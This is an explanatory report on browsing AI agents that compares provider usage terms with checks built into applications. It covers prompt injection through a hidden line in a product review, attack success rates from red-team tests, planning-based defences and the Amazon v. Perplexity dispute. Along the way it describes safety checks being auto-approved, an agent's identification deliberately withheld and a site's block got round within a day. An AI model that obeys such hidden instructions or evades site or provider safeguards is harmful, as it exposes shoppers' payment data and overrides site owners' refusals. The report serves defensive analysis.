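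No one currently has a duty to warn sites, but that duty would be easier to assign. If a model provider's classifiers caught the hidden line about the printer, the provider could warn the retailer, sending the page's address and the suspicious text but nothing about the users. The retailer wouldn't have to sign anything to receive the warning, and it could then delete the review containing the line.

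## Whether usage terms can do the work of checks in the application

The retailer has signed nothing, but the small company that built the shopping assistant has a contract with its model provider. The contract includes usage terms, which are the provider's rules for its customers and users. A provider can write a rule once and apply it to every application that uses its model, whereas each builder has to write and maintain its own checks. If terms worked as well as checks, small builders could skip much of the engineering they find hard.

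Usage terms work less well than checks in the application for most of what goes wrong with a browsing agent. They work by threatening a person or company with consequences, which doesn't prevent a model's mistake or block a stranger's hidden instruction. But terms can forbid an action because of its purpose, which code usually can't detect.

### What the providers ask for

Since 12 November 2026, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has made users "responsible for ensuring that agents they build or deploy" follow the policy, including when the agents act through browsers. The previous wording, preserved in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, only required agentic uses to comply and pointed to some examples. According to Infobae's *Anthropic prohíbe el maltrato a Claude* (2026), Anthropic revised the policy partly because of new kinds of misuse over the past year and partly to give clearer examples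 of how its rules apply to autonomous tasks.

Anthropic counts anyone who submits inputs to its products as a user, including the customers of applications built on Claude. If the shopping assistant ran on Claude, the policy would cover both the small company and the shopper, who may not know which model she is using. Anthropic has separate terms of service for individual plans and businesses. The consumer terms that took effect in October 2025 also make the account holder responsible for all activity under the account.

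The bans most relevant to browsing agents cover:

- fake accounts, personas and reviews that mislead people about who is behind them
- spam, phishing and other fraud
- access to accounts or systems without authorisation
- attacks that overload a server
- actions that "circumvent the guardrails or terms of other platforms or services".

Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* (2026) adds examples such as manipulating online polls, faking engagement on social media, and using someone's stored password to log in to their account without permission. When Anthropic first published this guidance, its *Usage policy update* (2025) described it as a supplement to the policy, not a replacement.

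The policy requires a qualified person to review advice or decisions in only eleven areas, including medicine, credit, hiring and housing. Ordinary shopping isn't one of them, and the finance entry covers investments and taxes, so an assistant could spend $250 without asking anyone and still comply. Consumer-facing agents that communicate with outside users must disclose that they are AI, but the policy doesn't require an agent to identify itself to a website's server.

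OpenAI and Google also give builders detailed safety advice in their technical guides. OpenAI tells builders to list the permitted sites and actions, limit the time, cost or number of steps, and ask the user before purchases and other actions that are hard to reverse. It counts typing sensitive information into a form as sending it, so the assistant should get the shopper's approval before it enters her card number and again before it places the order.

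Google asks builders to review its Prohibited Use Policy and the additional terms for its Gemini API. It also warns that computer use is a preview feature, and advises against using it for critical decisions, sensitive data or actions where nobody can correct a serious error. Buying something with a saved card comes fairly close to what Google advises against. But this is mostly engineering advice, and the model will usually still answer a builder that ignores it.

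### How a provider enforces its terms

Anthropic's Safeguards Team monitors how people use the company's products. If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn the customer or slow, limit, suspend or terminate their access. Acting on suspicion lets the company respond quickly, but it can also cut off an innocent customer. A warning makes sense in doubtful cases, and ConductAtlas reports, in a machine-written summary, that the November revision added warnings to the possible responses.

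Anthropic also blocks some outputs automatically, and says that a block doesn't by itself mean the user broke the policy. This distinction is sensible because the small company might lose only one answer to a mistaken block, but a mistaken suspension could shut down its whole product.

The provider can act only on what it detects. It may not know why a user wants an account on a website, or what the application did with a click the model proposed.

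A provider could also sue a customer for breach of contract, but it would usually have to prove what the customer did and what the provider lost as a result. When an agent floods a shop's server, the shop bears most of the loss. Suspension is quicker and needs no court, so it is likely to remain the main sanction.

The Insider's *Anthropic запретила грубое общение с ИИ Claude* reports a September 2026 enforcement case in which Anthropic blocked four accounts that staff and contractors of Russian state media had used to prepare articles. The case didn't involve browsing agents, and the number of blocked accounts doesn't show how many violations went unnoticed. To judge whether usage terms restrain browsing agents, outsiders would need to know how many violations by agents the provider found, how long it took to stop them, and roughly how many it missed.

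One of the November additions to Anthropic's policy, a ban on sustained and needless cruelty towards its models, suggests that the company doesn't want to rely on wording alone. Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* reports that the main way of enforcing the ban is Claude's ability to end the conversation. The sanction is mild, since the user can start another chat immediately, but it takes effect while the user is still breaking the rule.

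### Terms and checks compared

| | Usage terms | Application-side checks |
|---|---|---|
| Whom they bind | The builder and its users, but not the site or a stranger who attacks the agent | Every action that passes through the code, whoever caused it |
| When they act | Usually after the provider has detected a violation | Before the action takes effect |
| How finely they distinguish cases | By purpose and context | By facts the code can read, such as an address or a total, or by a classifier's guess |
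| What evidence they need | Suspicion for a suspension, proof for a contract claim | A reliable reading of the proposed action and the page |
| How they fail | Nobody notices the violation, or the sanction comes too late or hits the wrong customer | The builder leaves a gap, the code misreads the page, or the user approves without reading |
| Who can verify them | Anyone can read the rule, but only the provider knows how consistently it enforces it | The builder can test them, and so can outsiders with access to the application |

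Timing matters most when nobody can undo the action. If the assistant has sent the shopper's card number to a thief, suspending an account won't get the number back. Terms can also deter misuse before it happens, because a small company whose product depends on one provider's model has a strong reason to read the rules and design its application around them. Deterrence is a good argument for terms when the conduct is deliberate, such as selling a spam tool, but a weaker one when the harm comes from errors the company didn't foresee.

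Terms have a clearer advantage when people do the same thing for different reasons. Suppose two people each ask an agent to open fifty accounts on a shopping site. One works for the site and is testing its registration page, while the other wants to post fake reviews. The clicks could be identical. Anthropic's ban on fake accounts depends on whether they are meant to mislead people, so it forbids the second request but not the first. A limit in the application of one account per site would stop both. A classifier there could look for a purpose in the user's request, but the reviewer can claim to be a tester.

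Checks are usually easier to verify. A tester with access to the shopping assistant can try to make it place a $300 order and see whether a check stops it. Google advises developers to log screenshots, proposed actions, safety verdicts and executed actions, which could help an investigator find where a check failed. Outsiders have more trouble verifying what a provider does inside its model. The Next Web's *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see and control your screen* noted that Google had published no research or attack tests to support its claims about training against prompt injection.

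### Warnings that the builder's code must act on

Some guardrails, like Google's confirmation prompt, work only if the builder's code responds to a warning from the provider.

Google's current models have seven categories of action that can lead to a warning: payments, changes to sensitive records, messages, new accounts, changes to files and data, consent to cookies and privacy notices, and acceptance of legal terms. The safety system can allow an action, require confirmation or block it. Suppose the shopping assistant runs on one of these models and has put a $229 printer in the basket. The exchange would go like this:

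1. The application sends Google the shopper's request and a screenshot of the checkout page.
2. The model proposes a click on "Place order", and the safety system attaches a verdict that requires confirmation.
3. The application's code reads the verdict and asks the shopper.
4. If she approves, the code clicks the button. It then sends back a new screenshot with a field called `safety_acknowledgement` set to true.
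5. If she declines, the code doesn't click. It can give the model different feedback or end the session, as Google Cloud suggests.

The proposal in step 2 would look roughly like this:

```json
{
  "name": "click",
  "arguments": {
    "x": 812,
    "y": 640,
    "intent": "Place the order for the printer.",
    "safety_decision": {
      "decision": "require_confirmation",
      "explanation": "This action completes a purchase."
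    }
  }
}
```

The explanation may not contain enough for the shopper to decide. In Google's example, it is "Must check check-box". A careful builder would add the printer's name, the seller, the delivery address and the total.

Step 4 is weak because the acknowledgement goes back to Google only with the result of the click. If the code ignores the warning, the retailer already has the order by the time Google could notice. A developer posting as anant-acog reported that an earlier Gemini model's API rejected the next request when the acknowledgement was missing. That would stop the assistant from continuing, but it wouldn't cancel the order for the printer. The developer had clicked "Yes", and the software apparently failed to pass the answer on. Google could therefore tell that the field was missing, but not whether anyone had been asked.

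OpenAI's version has a similar limit. It can attach safety checks to a proposed action, each with an ID and sometimes a type and message, according to OpenAI's *Class ResponseComputerToolCallOutputItem.AcknowledgedSafetyCheck*. The application returns the IDs of the checks it acknowledges. None of these fields records who approved the action or what that person saw.

This makes it easy for a builder to acknowledge every check. In *Computer tool has unacknowledged safety check*, a 2025 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer kept getting errors because his code hadn't acknowledged the checks, one of which warned of "malicious_instructions". He asked how to stop the error or have the agent ignore it and continue. That is understandable from someone trying to get a program to run, and the quickest fix is to approve every check automatically.

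Steel, which supplies browsers for agents, offers starter code that does this. Steel's *Drive a browser with OpenAI Computer Use* tells builders to turn the setting off in production and have a person approve each check. It also says that a flagged action won't take effect until the application acknowledges the check. This is misleading because the builder's code performs the click and can do so before acknowledging the check. OpenAI's own sample is safer because it stops when a safety check arrives. OpenAI tells builders to add an approval step only when their application can handle it.

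A warning can also fail to appear. In *How to Acknowledge “Confirming action with user”*, another developer described a model that output a message about confirming an action with the user, although the list of safety checks was empty, so the code had nothing to act on and the task got stuck. Both forum threads concern an older preview version, and OpenAI shut down that version's model on 23 July 2026, according to Orgo, another supplier of computers for agents. The threads illustrate how the arrangement can fail, but they are not evidence of how often it fails now.

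When the model writes a program instead of proposing clicks, OpenAI's sample code for builders prints the program and runs it only if a person types "yes". This might work for a developer testing an agent, but few shoppers can tell from a page of JavaScript what it will buy. The small company would have to pause the program before checkout and show the shopper the order in plain language.

Anthropic's classifiers for prompt injection steer the model towards checking with the user, so the small company can't lose this protection by forgetting to read a field. But the model still has to react properly, and the application has to give it a way to ask.

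### Terms that require checks

A provider could also use its terms to make builders install checks. Anthropic's policy already does this for machines that can hurt people. If a model controls a robot arm without human approval of each action, a qualified person must be able to stop the arm. Any limits on its speed or force "must be enforced by the equipment or a controller independent of model output". The policy also bans intentionally bypassing guardrails in Anthropic's products, so Anthropic can penalise customers for disabling a check as well as for causing harm.

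Anthropic has no equivalent rule for browsers. Part of the reason may be that a robot arm can injure someone, and that a safe speed is easier to specify than safe behaviour on an arbitrary website. But a spending limit is as easy to specify as a speed limit. A provider could reasonably require any agent that pays for things to have a spending limit enforced by code outside the model and a confirmation before each payment.

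Enforcing such a rule would be harder. The provider can't tell from its own servers whether the confirmation screen showed the right price or appeared at all. It would need test reports, access to logs or an outside audit, and a small builder would have to pay for some of that. Builders whose agents only read pages would avoid the cost if the provider required these checks only for applications that can spend money or send messages.

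### Four ways the printer order can go wrong

Suppose now that the shopping assistant runs on Claude, so that Anthropic's policy applies to it.

The policy does little about the hidden line in the printer review. It bans phishing, but the stranger who wrote the line may never have used an Anthropic product, in which case Anthropic has no account to suspend. The small company is still responsible for making sure its agent follows the policy, which gives it a reason to prepare for such attacks but doesn't help an assistant already reading the review. The company's own checks can help. An allowlist would block the link, and a pause before entering card details would give the shopper a chance to notice an unfamiliar address. But neither the policy nor these checks would remove the review, so the next shopper's assistant will read it too.

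Terms are much more useful against a customer who asks the assistant to open two hundred accounts and praise a particular printer from each. The policy prohibits fake accounts and fake reviews. Anthropic can suspend whoever breaks the rule, and it forbids banned users to return through another account. However, the small company holds the Anthropic account, so Anthropic might first have to warn the company, which would then remove the customer.

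The company's code could act sooner by refusing the request or limiting how many accounts the assistant may register on one site. A confirmation step like Google's for new accounts would do almost nothing here, because the customer would approve it. Suspending the customer won't delete fifty accounts the assistant has already opened. The retailer has to find and remove them, and the customer can try again with an open-weight model.

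Anthropic's usage policy doesn't cover wrong purchases. Suppose the assistant orders a $240 inkjet when the shopper wanted a laser printer. The order breaks none of the policy's prohibitions, and shopping isn't one of the areas that require human review. The clause about responsibility for agents concerns compliance with the policy, which doesn't require a purchase to match what the shopper wanted.

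A spending limit wouldn't catch the error either, because $240 is within the budget. The code would have to compare more of the order with the request. OpenAI shows how strict such a comparison can be in an exercise where an agent makes a visitor badge for someone called Mira. The code lets the agent type only that name and press only the button that creates the badge, then checks that the badge is there. This works because the developer knows the correct result beforehand. The small company doesn't know which printer the shopper will choose, but it can compare the type of printer, the address and the total with what she asked for.

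It can also let her review the order before it is placed. Google suggests instructing the agent to fill in everything and stop just before the final button, so the shopper has a fair chance of noticing the word "inkjet". If she approves, the code should check the retailer's confirmation page rather than rely on the model's report that it bought the right thing. None of this helps if the retailer has mislabelled the printer, or if the shopper forgot to mention that it has to fit on a narrow shelf. The retailer decides whether she can return it.

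Whether an assistant that ignores the retailer's ban on agents also breaks Anthropic's policy depends on what the policy means by circumventing another platform's terms. The clause could cover any purchase the assistant makes, because the retailer's terms forbid it, or only evasion, such as disguising the agent or getting around a block. The narrower reading seems more likely, since the clause is in a section on fraudulent, abusive and predatory practices. If it is correct, an assistant that shops openly could comply with Anthropic's policy while breaking the retailer's terms. The retailer could complain to Anthropic on either reading, but only if it notices the assistant and can work out that it runs on Claude.

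The small company could write a check that keeps the assistant away from retailers known to ban agents. It could also have the assistant stop at a CAPTCHA and ask the shopper what to do, as Google recommends in its suggested instructions. Google's safety category for legal terms wouldn't help much, because it stops a model from accepting terms by itself, and the shopper accepted the retailer's terms herself when she opened her account. Code can apply a decision about the ban to every visit, but the company has to decide first, and Anthropic's wording leaves it unclear which decision would comply.

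## How well each party can stop instructions hidden in web pages

When the shopping assistant reads the printer reviews, the model receives the shopper's request, the small company's instructions and the reviews as a single sequence of text. Nothing in that sequence reliably separates the instructions the model should follow from the text it should only read. Database software can avoid a similar problem by accepting a command and its data separately, so that it never runs the data as a command, but a language model has no separate input for data.

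Application builders can try to mark text from web pages. Google describes wrapping it in special characters or tags and telling the model to treat everything inside as data. But the tags are also text in the model's input, so an attacker who guesses the closing tag can put it in a review, followed by instructions that appear to be outside the marked text. Google therefore considers this method suitable only where the risk is low.

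The model can't ignore every instruction on a page either. "Enter your postcode to see delivery dates" is an instruction, and the assistant has to follow it to buy the printer. The hidden line is hostile because it serves a stranger's purpose instead of the shopper's, and the model has to infer that from the text.

### What an attack success rate measures

Tests of browsing agents usually give an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the agent does what the hidden text asks. Suppose an attack works 1% of the time. The probability that it works at least once in 100 independent tries is

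1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.63.

An attacker can easily make a hundred attempts on the web by posting the same instruction under a hundred products. If 100,000 assistants read it, a 1% success rate means about 1,000 successful attacks on average, whether or not the attempts are independent.

The 63% figure assumes that attempts are independent, and real attempts are not fully independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. A single "very strong" attack got past Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases. The last column shows what that rate would produce over repeated attempts if every attempt were independent.

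| Attempts | Measured success | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

Averaging could explain part of the gap. If an attack never worked on half of all tasks and worked 2% of the time on the other half, its average success rate would still be 1%. But the chance of at least one success in 100 tries on a randomly chosen task would be only 43%, because repeated tries would never succeed on the immune half.

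An attacker who learns from failed attempts can do better than the formula predicts. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) adapted attacks to 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules). The attacks broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most of the developers had originally reported almost no successful attacks.

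Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a test in which Gray Swan ran two versions of an automated attacker, Shade, on the same 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Against Claude Opus 5 without extra safeguards, the older version succeeded in 2.68% of attempts. The newer version, which Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93%.

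Anthropic regards the newer test as a stress test, because Shade trained on the same scenarios it then attacked. Real attackers usually don't know the target's exact set-up, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. That reasoning is fair for a company's private coding agent but less reassuring for a shopping assistant that anyone can sign up for, since an attacker can practise on their own page and post only the version that works.

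### What the newest provider tests found

Anthropic publishes unusually detailed results for agents in a browser. The table combines its earlier test of Opus 4.5 with tests from its July 2026 system card for Opus 5 and the September card. The safeguard in the 2026 tests is auto mode, which combines classifiers that inspect what the agent reads (Anthropic calls them probes) with a classifier that vets its actions.

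| Test | Model | Attempts per environment | Success, model alone | Success, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier test, automated attacker that adapts | Opus 4.5 | 100 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| July 2026, 129 environments, attacks by professional testers | Opus 4.8 | 10 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| | Opus 5 | 10 | 3.70% | 0% |
| September 2026, 110 environments, attacks developed against Opus 4.7 | Fable 5 | 10 | 6.04% | 0.09% |
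| | Opus 5 | 10 | 2.09% | 0% |
| | Fable 5.1 | 10 | 2.64% | 0% |

Only rows from the same test are safe to compare. Opus 4.8 faced different attacks in different environments than Opus 4.5 did, so it was not necessarily worse at resisting attacks. Opus 5's improvement from 3.70% to 2.09% could be entirely due to the change of test.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasts July's result of zero successful attacks with OpenAI's December admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The July result is impressive, but it doesn't contradict OpenAI. The 110 environments in the September test were not a random sample of what agents meet on the web, and even if they had been, zero successful attacks would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.7% of environments. The testers had written the September attacks against an older model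 and did not adapt them to auto mode, so the result doesn't show what an attacker could do after studying auto mode.

The zero also comes from Anthropic's tests of the models inside its own product, Claude Cowork, where Anthropic is both model provider and application builder. If the small company builds its shopping assistant on Opus 5, it gets the model's resistance and perhaps the classifiers that inspect incoming content, but it would still have to supply its own check on outgoing actions.

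A builder who picked Fable 5.1 for its resistance to hidden instructions would not have got that resistance on every request. When Anthropic's classifiers for dangerous cyber or biology content stop Fable 5.1 from answering, an older model answers instead. These substitutions accounted for 21 of the 29 successful browser attacks on Fable 5.1, and 20 of the 21 succeeded against Opus 4.8. The classifiers had therefore made the agent easier to hijack.

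Test settings can matter as much as the model. Gray Swan discovered that some runs Anthropic had labelled "without thinking" had let the model reason before acting. Opus 5's rate in this category for computer use, where the model works through a graphical screen, was 0.39% in July. It was 3.57% in September, with the error corrected, though the September test also allowed substitute models to answer.

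How well a model resists hidden instructions in one setting is a poor guide to how well it resists them in another. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a coding environment. In a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6% of cases. Safeguards reduced the latter figure only to 57.1%. Newer models do far better in graphical interfaces, but a builder should still ask for results from the kind of interface its agent will use.

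Comparisons between companies are less common. Gray Swan built one benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several model developers. It covers 28 scenarios and contains 1,130 attacks that were chosen because they worked on many models. In the July results, an attacker's chance of succeeding within 15 attempts was 2.0% against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

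Anthropic published these figures and had an interest in them. Claude ran without additional safeguards, while the other models ran on public services that may have had some, which would, if anything, have favoured Anthropic's rivals. Gemini 3.1 Pro's result isn't comparable at all, because competitors attacked that model, among others, when they created the test.

Later Claude models have mostly kept these gains. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test it includes, but it also reports that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. Small builders may prefer a cheaper model, such as Claude Haiku 5.5. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026), Haiku 5.5 largely matches Anthropic's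 leading models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. On Gray Swan's separate benchmark, it was weaker than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, and most of its remaining weakness was on graphical screens, where many browsing agents work.

### What outsiders found

Independent testers keep getting past the guardrails on AI agents. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company LayerX bypassed the guardrails of several AI browsers, including ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet. A month later, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) described four research teams that had broken AI agents, including Claude's Chrome extension, within ten days.

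Such demonstrations show that an attack is possible, but not how often it would work. They are compatible with a 0% result on Anthropic's 110 environments, because a new attack can work even if all the tested ones fail. PromptArmor claims successful attacks on leading models from every provider in *FrontierBreach*, its benchmark of agents doing business tasks. PromptArmor sells AI security, so it benefits from reporting a high success rate, just as Anthropic benefits from reporting a low one.

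### Does training on more attacks help?

A provider that can afford an internal attack team can collect thousands of working attacks and train on them, but the number of attacks is a poor measure of how well the training protects the model. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm. They ran two automated attack tools against the same small model on 560 practice tasks, retrained a separate version of the model on each tool's successful attacks, and then tested both versions on attacks that neither had seen.

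| Attack tool used for training | Working attacks found | Tasks hijacked afterwards, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| PISmith | 7,132 | 19 of 40 |
| RL-Hammer | 4,282 | 11 of 40 |

Forty tasks is a small sample, and the team had chosen them because simple attacks already worked on the unprotected model. But the larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of their four set-ups. This is probably because a tool that finds a working trick, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, keeps rewording it, so the model learns to resist little beyond that trick.

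The PIPETTE system rewards an attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Attackers who rewrote their injections over about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 hard tasks. When there was no attack, the agent completed 64.95% of tasks, up from 61.86% before training. This is encouraging for the provider's case, since Li and Zhao had found that a model trained to reject injections often abandoned harmless tasks. However, the result comes from small models and needs to be confirmed on the large ones that most browsing agents use.

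### Planning before reading

An application builder can't retrain a large provider's model, but it can decide which text reaches the part of the system that chooses actions. CaMeL, which researchers from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is the best-known design of this kind. It works as follows:

1. A planning model sees the user's request but no outside content, and writes a short program of steps.
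2. A second model reads the outside content and returns the values that the program needs, such as a price. It can't use any tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares those origins with the builder's rules and refuses a call that breaks one.

In the printer example, the plan might be to search the retailer's site, extract the type and price of each printer, and order the cheapest laser model under $250. The hidden line in the review would reach only the second model, which cannot add a step to the plan. A rule could also allow the card number to be sent only to the retailer's checkout.

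CaMeL's developers tested it on AgentDojo, a public set of everyday tasks such as handling email and making bank transfers. It completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without the defence. That is a modest drop for a guarantee that doesn't depend on recognising the attack, because the model that reads untrusted text has no tools, however often an attacker rewrites the hidden instructions.

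The guarantee covers what the agent does with information but doesn't ensure that the information is true. A false review can still make a bad printer look good, and the second model may return the wrong price. The builder's rules also have to be right. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares CaMeL with a sandbox that can only permit or forbid email. If the sandbox permits email, a hijacked agent can send private data in a plausible message. CaMeL can check where the message's contents came from and refuse to send that particular email.

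*Operationalizing CaMeL* also criticises the design's use of a restricted form of Python for the plans, because convenient features such as variables that can change type make it hard to prove in advance where information will flow. The paper proposes a purpose-built language with limited loops and simple conditions. This would be easier to check, but builders would have to learn and maintain it.

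Arbitrary websites are the hardest case for these defences. AgentDojo gives the agent named tools with known inputs, while a browsing agent often can't choose its next click until it has seen the page. A planner could prepare branches in advance, for instance for a shop that asks for an account before checkout, but the page would still influence which branch the agent takes. The 77% figure therefore may not hold for open-ended browsing. SPIDES, which Zverev and colleagues built for web pages, addresses the same problem by labelling each part of a page, but the site must supply accurate labels.

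Builders who don't want to redesign their agents can add a detector that screens what the agent reads. Google suggests that when the detector finds an injection, it should return an error to the agent instead of the text. In the experiment with PIPETTE, the detector PromptGuard blocked slightly more injections than PIPETTE did under one attack, but the agent behind it finished only 16.19% of the users' real tasks, because PromptGuard threw away the whole email or document along with the attack. On a shop's page, a vandal could post one suspicious review and stop every assistant that uses such a detector from buying a printer.

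### Hostile text on honest sites

Unlike either company, the retailer can stop reviewers from hiding the line. Reviewers can post white text on a white background only if the retailer lets them control how their text looks. If it accepted only plain text, the line would appear in ordinary type, where shoppers could see and report it. The retailer wouldn't need to detect attacks to do this, but a model could still obey the visible line.

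Detecting hostile reviews is harder because they are rare. Suppose a shop receives 100,000 reviews, ten of which contain instructions to AI agents, and its filter catches nine of the ten but wrongly flags 1% of honest reviews. Moderators would have to look through about 1,000 honest reviews to find nine attacks. The shop could reduce the work by screening only reviews that contain links, but it would miss attacks without them.

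A site that offers tools through WebMCP can also warn agents that a tool's output may include text from strangers, such as user comments. Google describes an annotation for this called "untrustedContentHint". The builder still has to tell its model what the hint means, and a careless site may leave the hint out.

Some sites can't easily separate legitimate instructions from hostile ones. Programmers constantly write instructions on GitHub as they discuss and review code, and a filter that removed them would make the site useless. infosecge's *Comment and Control*, a post on a personal blog, describes research by Aonan Guan and two Johns Hopkins researchers in which one family of attacks used text on GitHub to hijack coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub itself. GitHub ran the site and supplied one of the agents, but that didn't prevent the attack.

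The tests above all measure how often an agent obeys hostile text that has already reached it, not how well a site keeps that text out. Anthropic selected its browser environments to make sure the agent would encounter the attack. A shop that removed 90% of hostile reviews would cut attacks reaching agents roughly tenfold without changing any of the published rates. That would help every visiting agent, including those with weak models, but sites would have to publish their own measurements before a builder could rely on it.

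### When two defences miss the same attack

Two defences that each stop 90% of attacks let through 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% only if their failures are independent. In general, the share that gets past both is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first has missed).

If both miss the same attacks, the second stops nothing that the first let through, and 10% get through. If they miss only some of the same attacks, the share that gets through is between the two.

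Anthropic argues that auto mode's two layers fail independently because one examines incoming content and the other examines outgoing actions. This separation should help, but it doesn't guarantee independence. Outsiders can't check the claim because the browser tests had no successful attacks on Opus 5 or Fable 5.1, and there are no separate results for each layer.

The coding results with the stronger attacker do allow a rough check of whether the model and the classifiers that inspect its incoming text fail independently. If so, the classifiers should stop about the same proportion of the attacks that would otherwise succeed against each model.

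| Model, with thinking | Success without classifiers | Success with classifiers | Share of successes remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 20% |
| Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 23% |
| Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 39% |
| Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 81% |

The classifiers stopped four-fifths of the attacks that worked on Opus 5, but less than a fifth of those that worked on Sonnet 5, the most resistant model. Attacks good enough to get past Sonnet 5 seem to have been mostly good enough to get past the classifiers too. A builder who multiplied the model's failure rate by the classifiers' would therefore underestimate the risk from the attacks that matter most.

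### Whose failure the others can contain

If the retailer leaves the hostile review in place, the model provider and the application builder can usually still prevent the theft. Both have to be prepared for hostile text anyway because malicious sites will never remove it, so the retailer's failure is a poor excuse for either of them.

If the model follows the hidden instruction, the small company can still contain the damage as long as the hostile action looks different from the permitted ones, as sending the card number to a stranger's page does.

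The small company's own failure is the hardest to contain. If its code lets the agent send card details anywhere, only the model and the provider's classifiers can prevent the theft. In September, Opus 5 without safeguards gave way in 2.09% of cases. At that rate, about 2,090 of every 100,000 assistants that read the review would hand over a card number. The test conditions make that rate an unreliable forecast for real shoppers, but even a rate a hundred times lower would leave about 20 victims. This is a strong reason to make the builder responsible for limiting what a hijacked agent can do, and the provider responsible for measuring how often hijacking happens in the configuration that builders buy.

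Neither the model provider nor the application builder can do much about a review that contains no instructions but lies about the printer. Nothing in the review signals that it is false, and the application has no grounds to block the resulting order, which is for a laser printer within the shopper's budget from the right shop. The retailer can at least check its sales records to see whether the reviewer bought the printer.

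## Whose permission counts when the user and the site disagree

The shopper and an honest retailer both want the fake review gone, but they disagree about whether the assistant may use the site. She has asked it to buy a printer through her account, and the retailer's terms ban AI agents. The small company can't write a rule for this case until it knows whether her permission is enough.

The leading American case is *Amazon v. Perplexity*, which grew out of Amazon's objection to Perplexity's Comet browser. A trial judge sided with Amazon in March 2026, and an appeals court sided with Perplexity in August. The appeals court held that the customer, not Perplexity, was entering Amazon's computers, so it did not need to decide whether a customer's permission overrides a shop's refusal.

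### From a blocked browser to an injunction

Comet runs on the user's own computer, as Chrome does, and has an optional AI agent called the Assistant. When someone asks the Assistant to find a product on Amazon, it works like this:

1. The browser requests a page from Amazon's server and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions for navigating the page.
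4. The Assistant carries out the instructions in the browser, which sends any new request to Amazon.

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in the Amazon store. Amazon also wanted Comet to identify its agent in the User-Agent header so that Amazon could block it. Perplexity chose not to identify the agent, according to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026).

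According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleges in its complaint that it put up a barrier on 19 August 2025 to keep Comet out of customers' private accounts. Within 24 hours, Perplexity allegedly released an update that got round it. Amazon says it then raised the matter twice with Perplexity's chief executive.

In its cease-and-desist letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of deliberately evading identification and of claiming broad rights to collect customers' passwords and payment methods while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them safe. Amazon also complained that Comet didn't let customers add products to an existing delivery, which is about how Amazon wants people to shop, not about security. Perplexity answered that users' credentials stayed on their own devices and that Amazon was "more interested in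 serving you ads", as Insurance Journal (2025) reported.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and its Californian counterpart, the CDAFA, which are computer-crime laws that also let victims bring civil claims. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is undecided. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Wins Preliminary Injunction Against Perplexity’s Comet* quotes her finding that Perplexity had entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". On this view an agent needs permission from both the user and the site, and the site can refuse even when the account belongs to the user.

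The order would have barred Perplexity from using agents in the password-protected parts of Amazon's systems and from creating accounts for agents to use, and required it to destroy Amazon data collected through Comet. Chesney nevertheless thought it was a close question whether Amazon would win, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The order never took effect because Chesney paused it for a week and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, put it on hold on 17 March, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

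### Why the court decided that the user was entering

To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or went beyond its authorisation, and so obtained information. It also had to show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. The outcome of the appeal depended on the meaning of "accessed".

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court interpreted "access" in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to mean entering a computer system or a particular part of it, such as a folder or database. The case concerned a police officer who used his own valid login to look up a licence plate for money. He was allowed to use the database, so he didn't break this law by using it for a bad reason.

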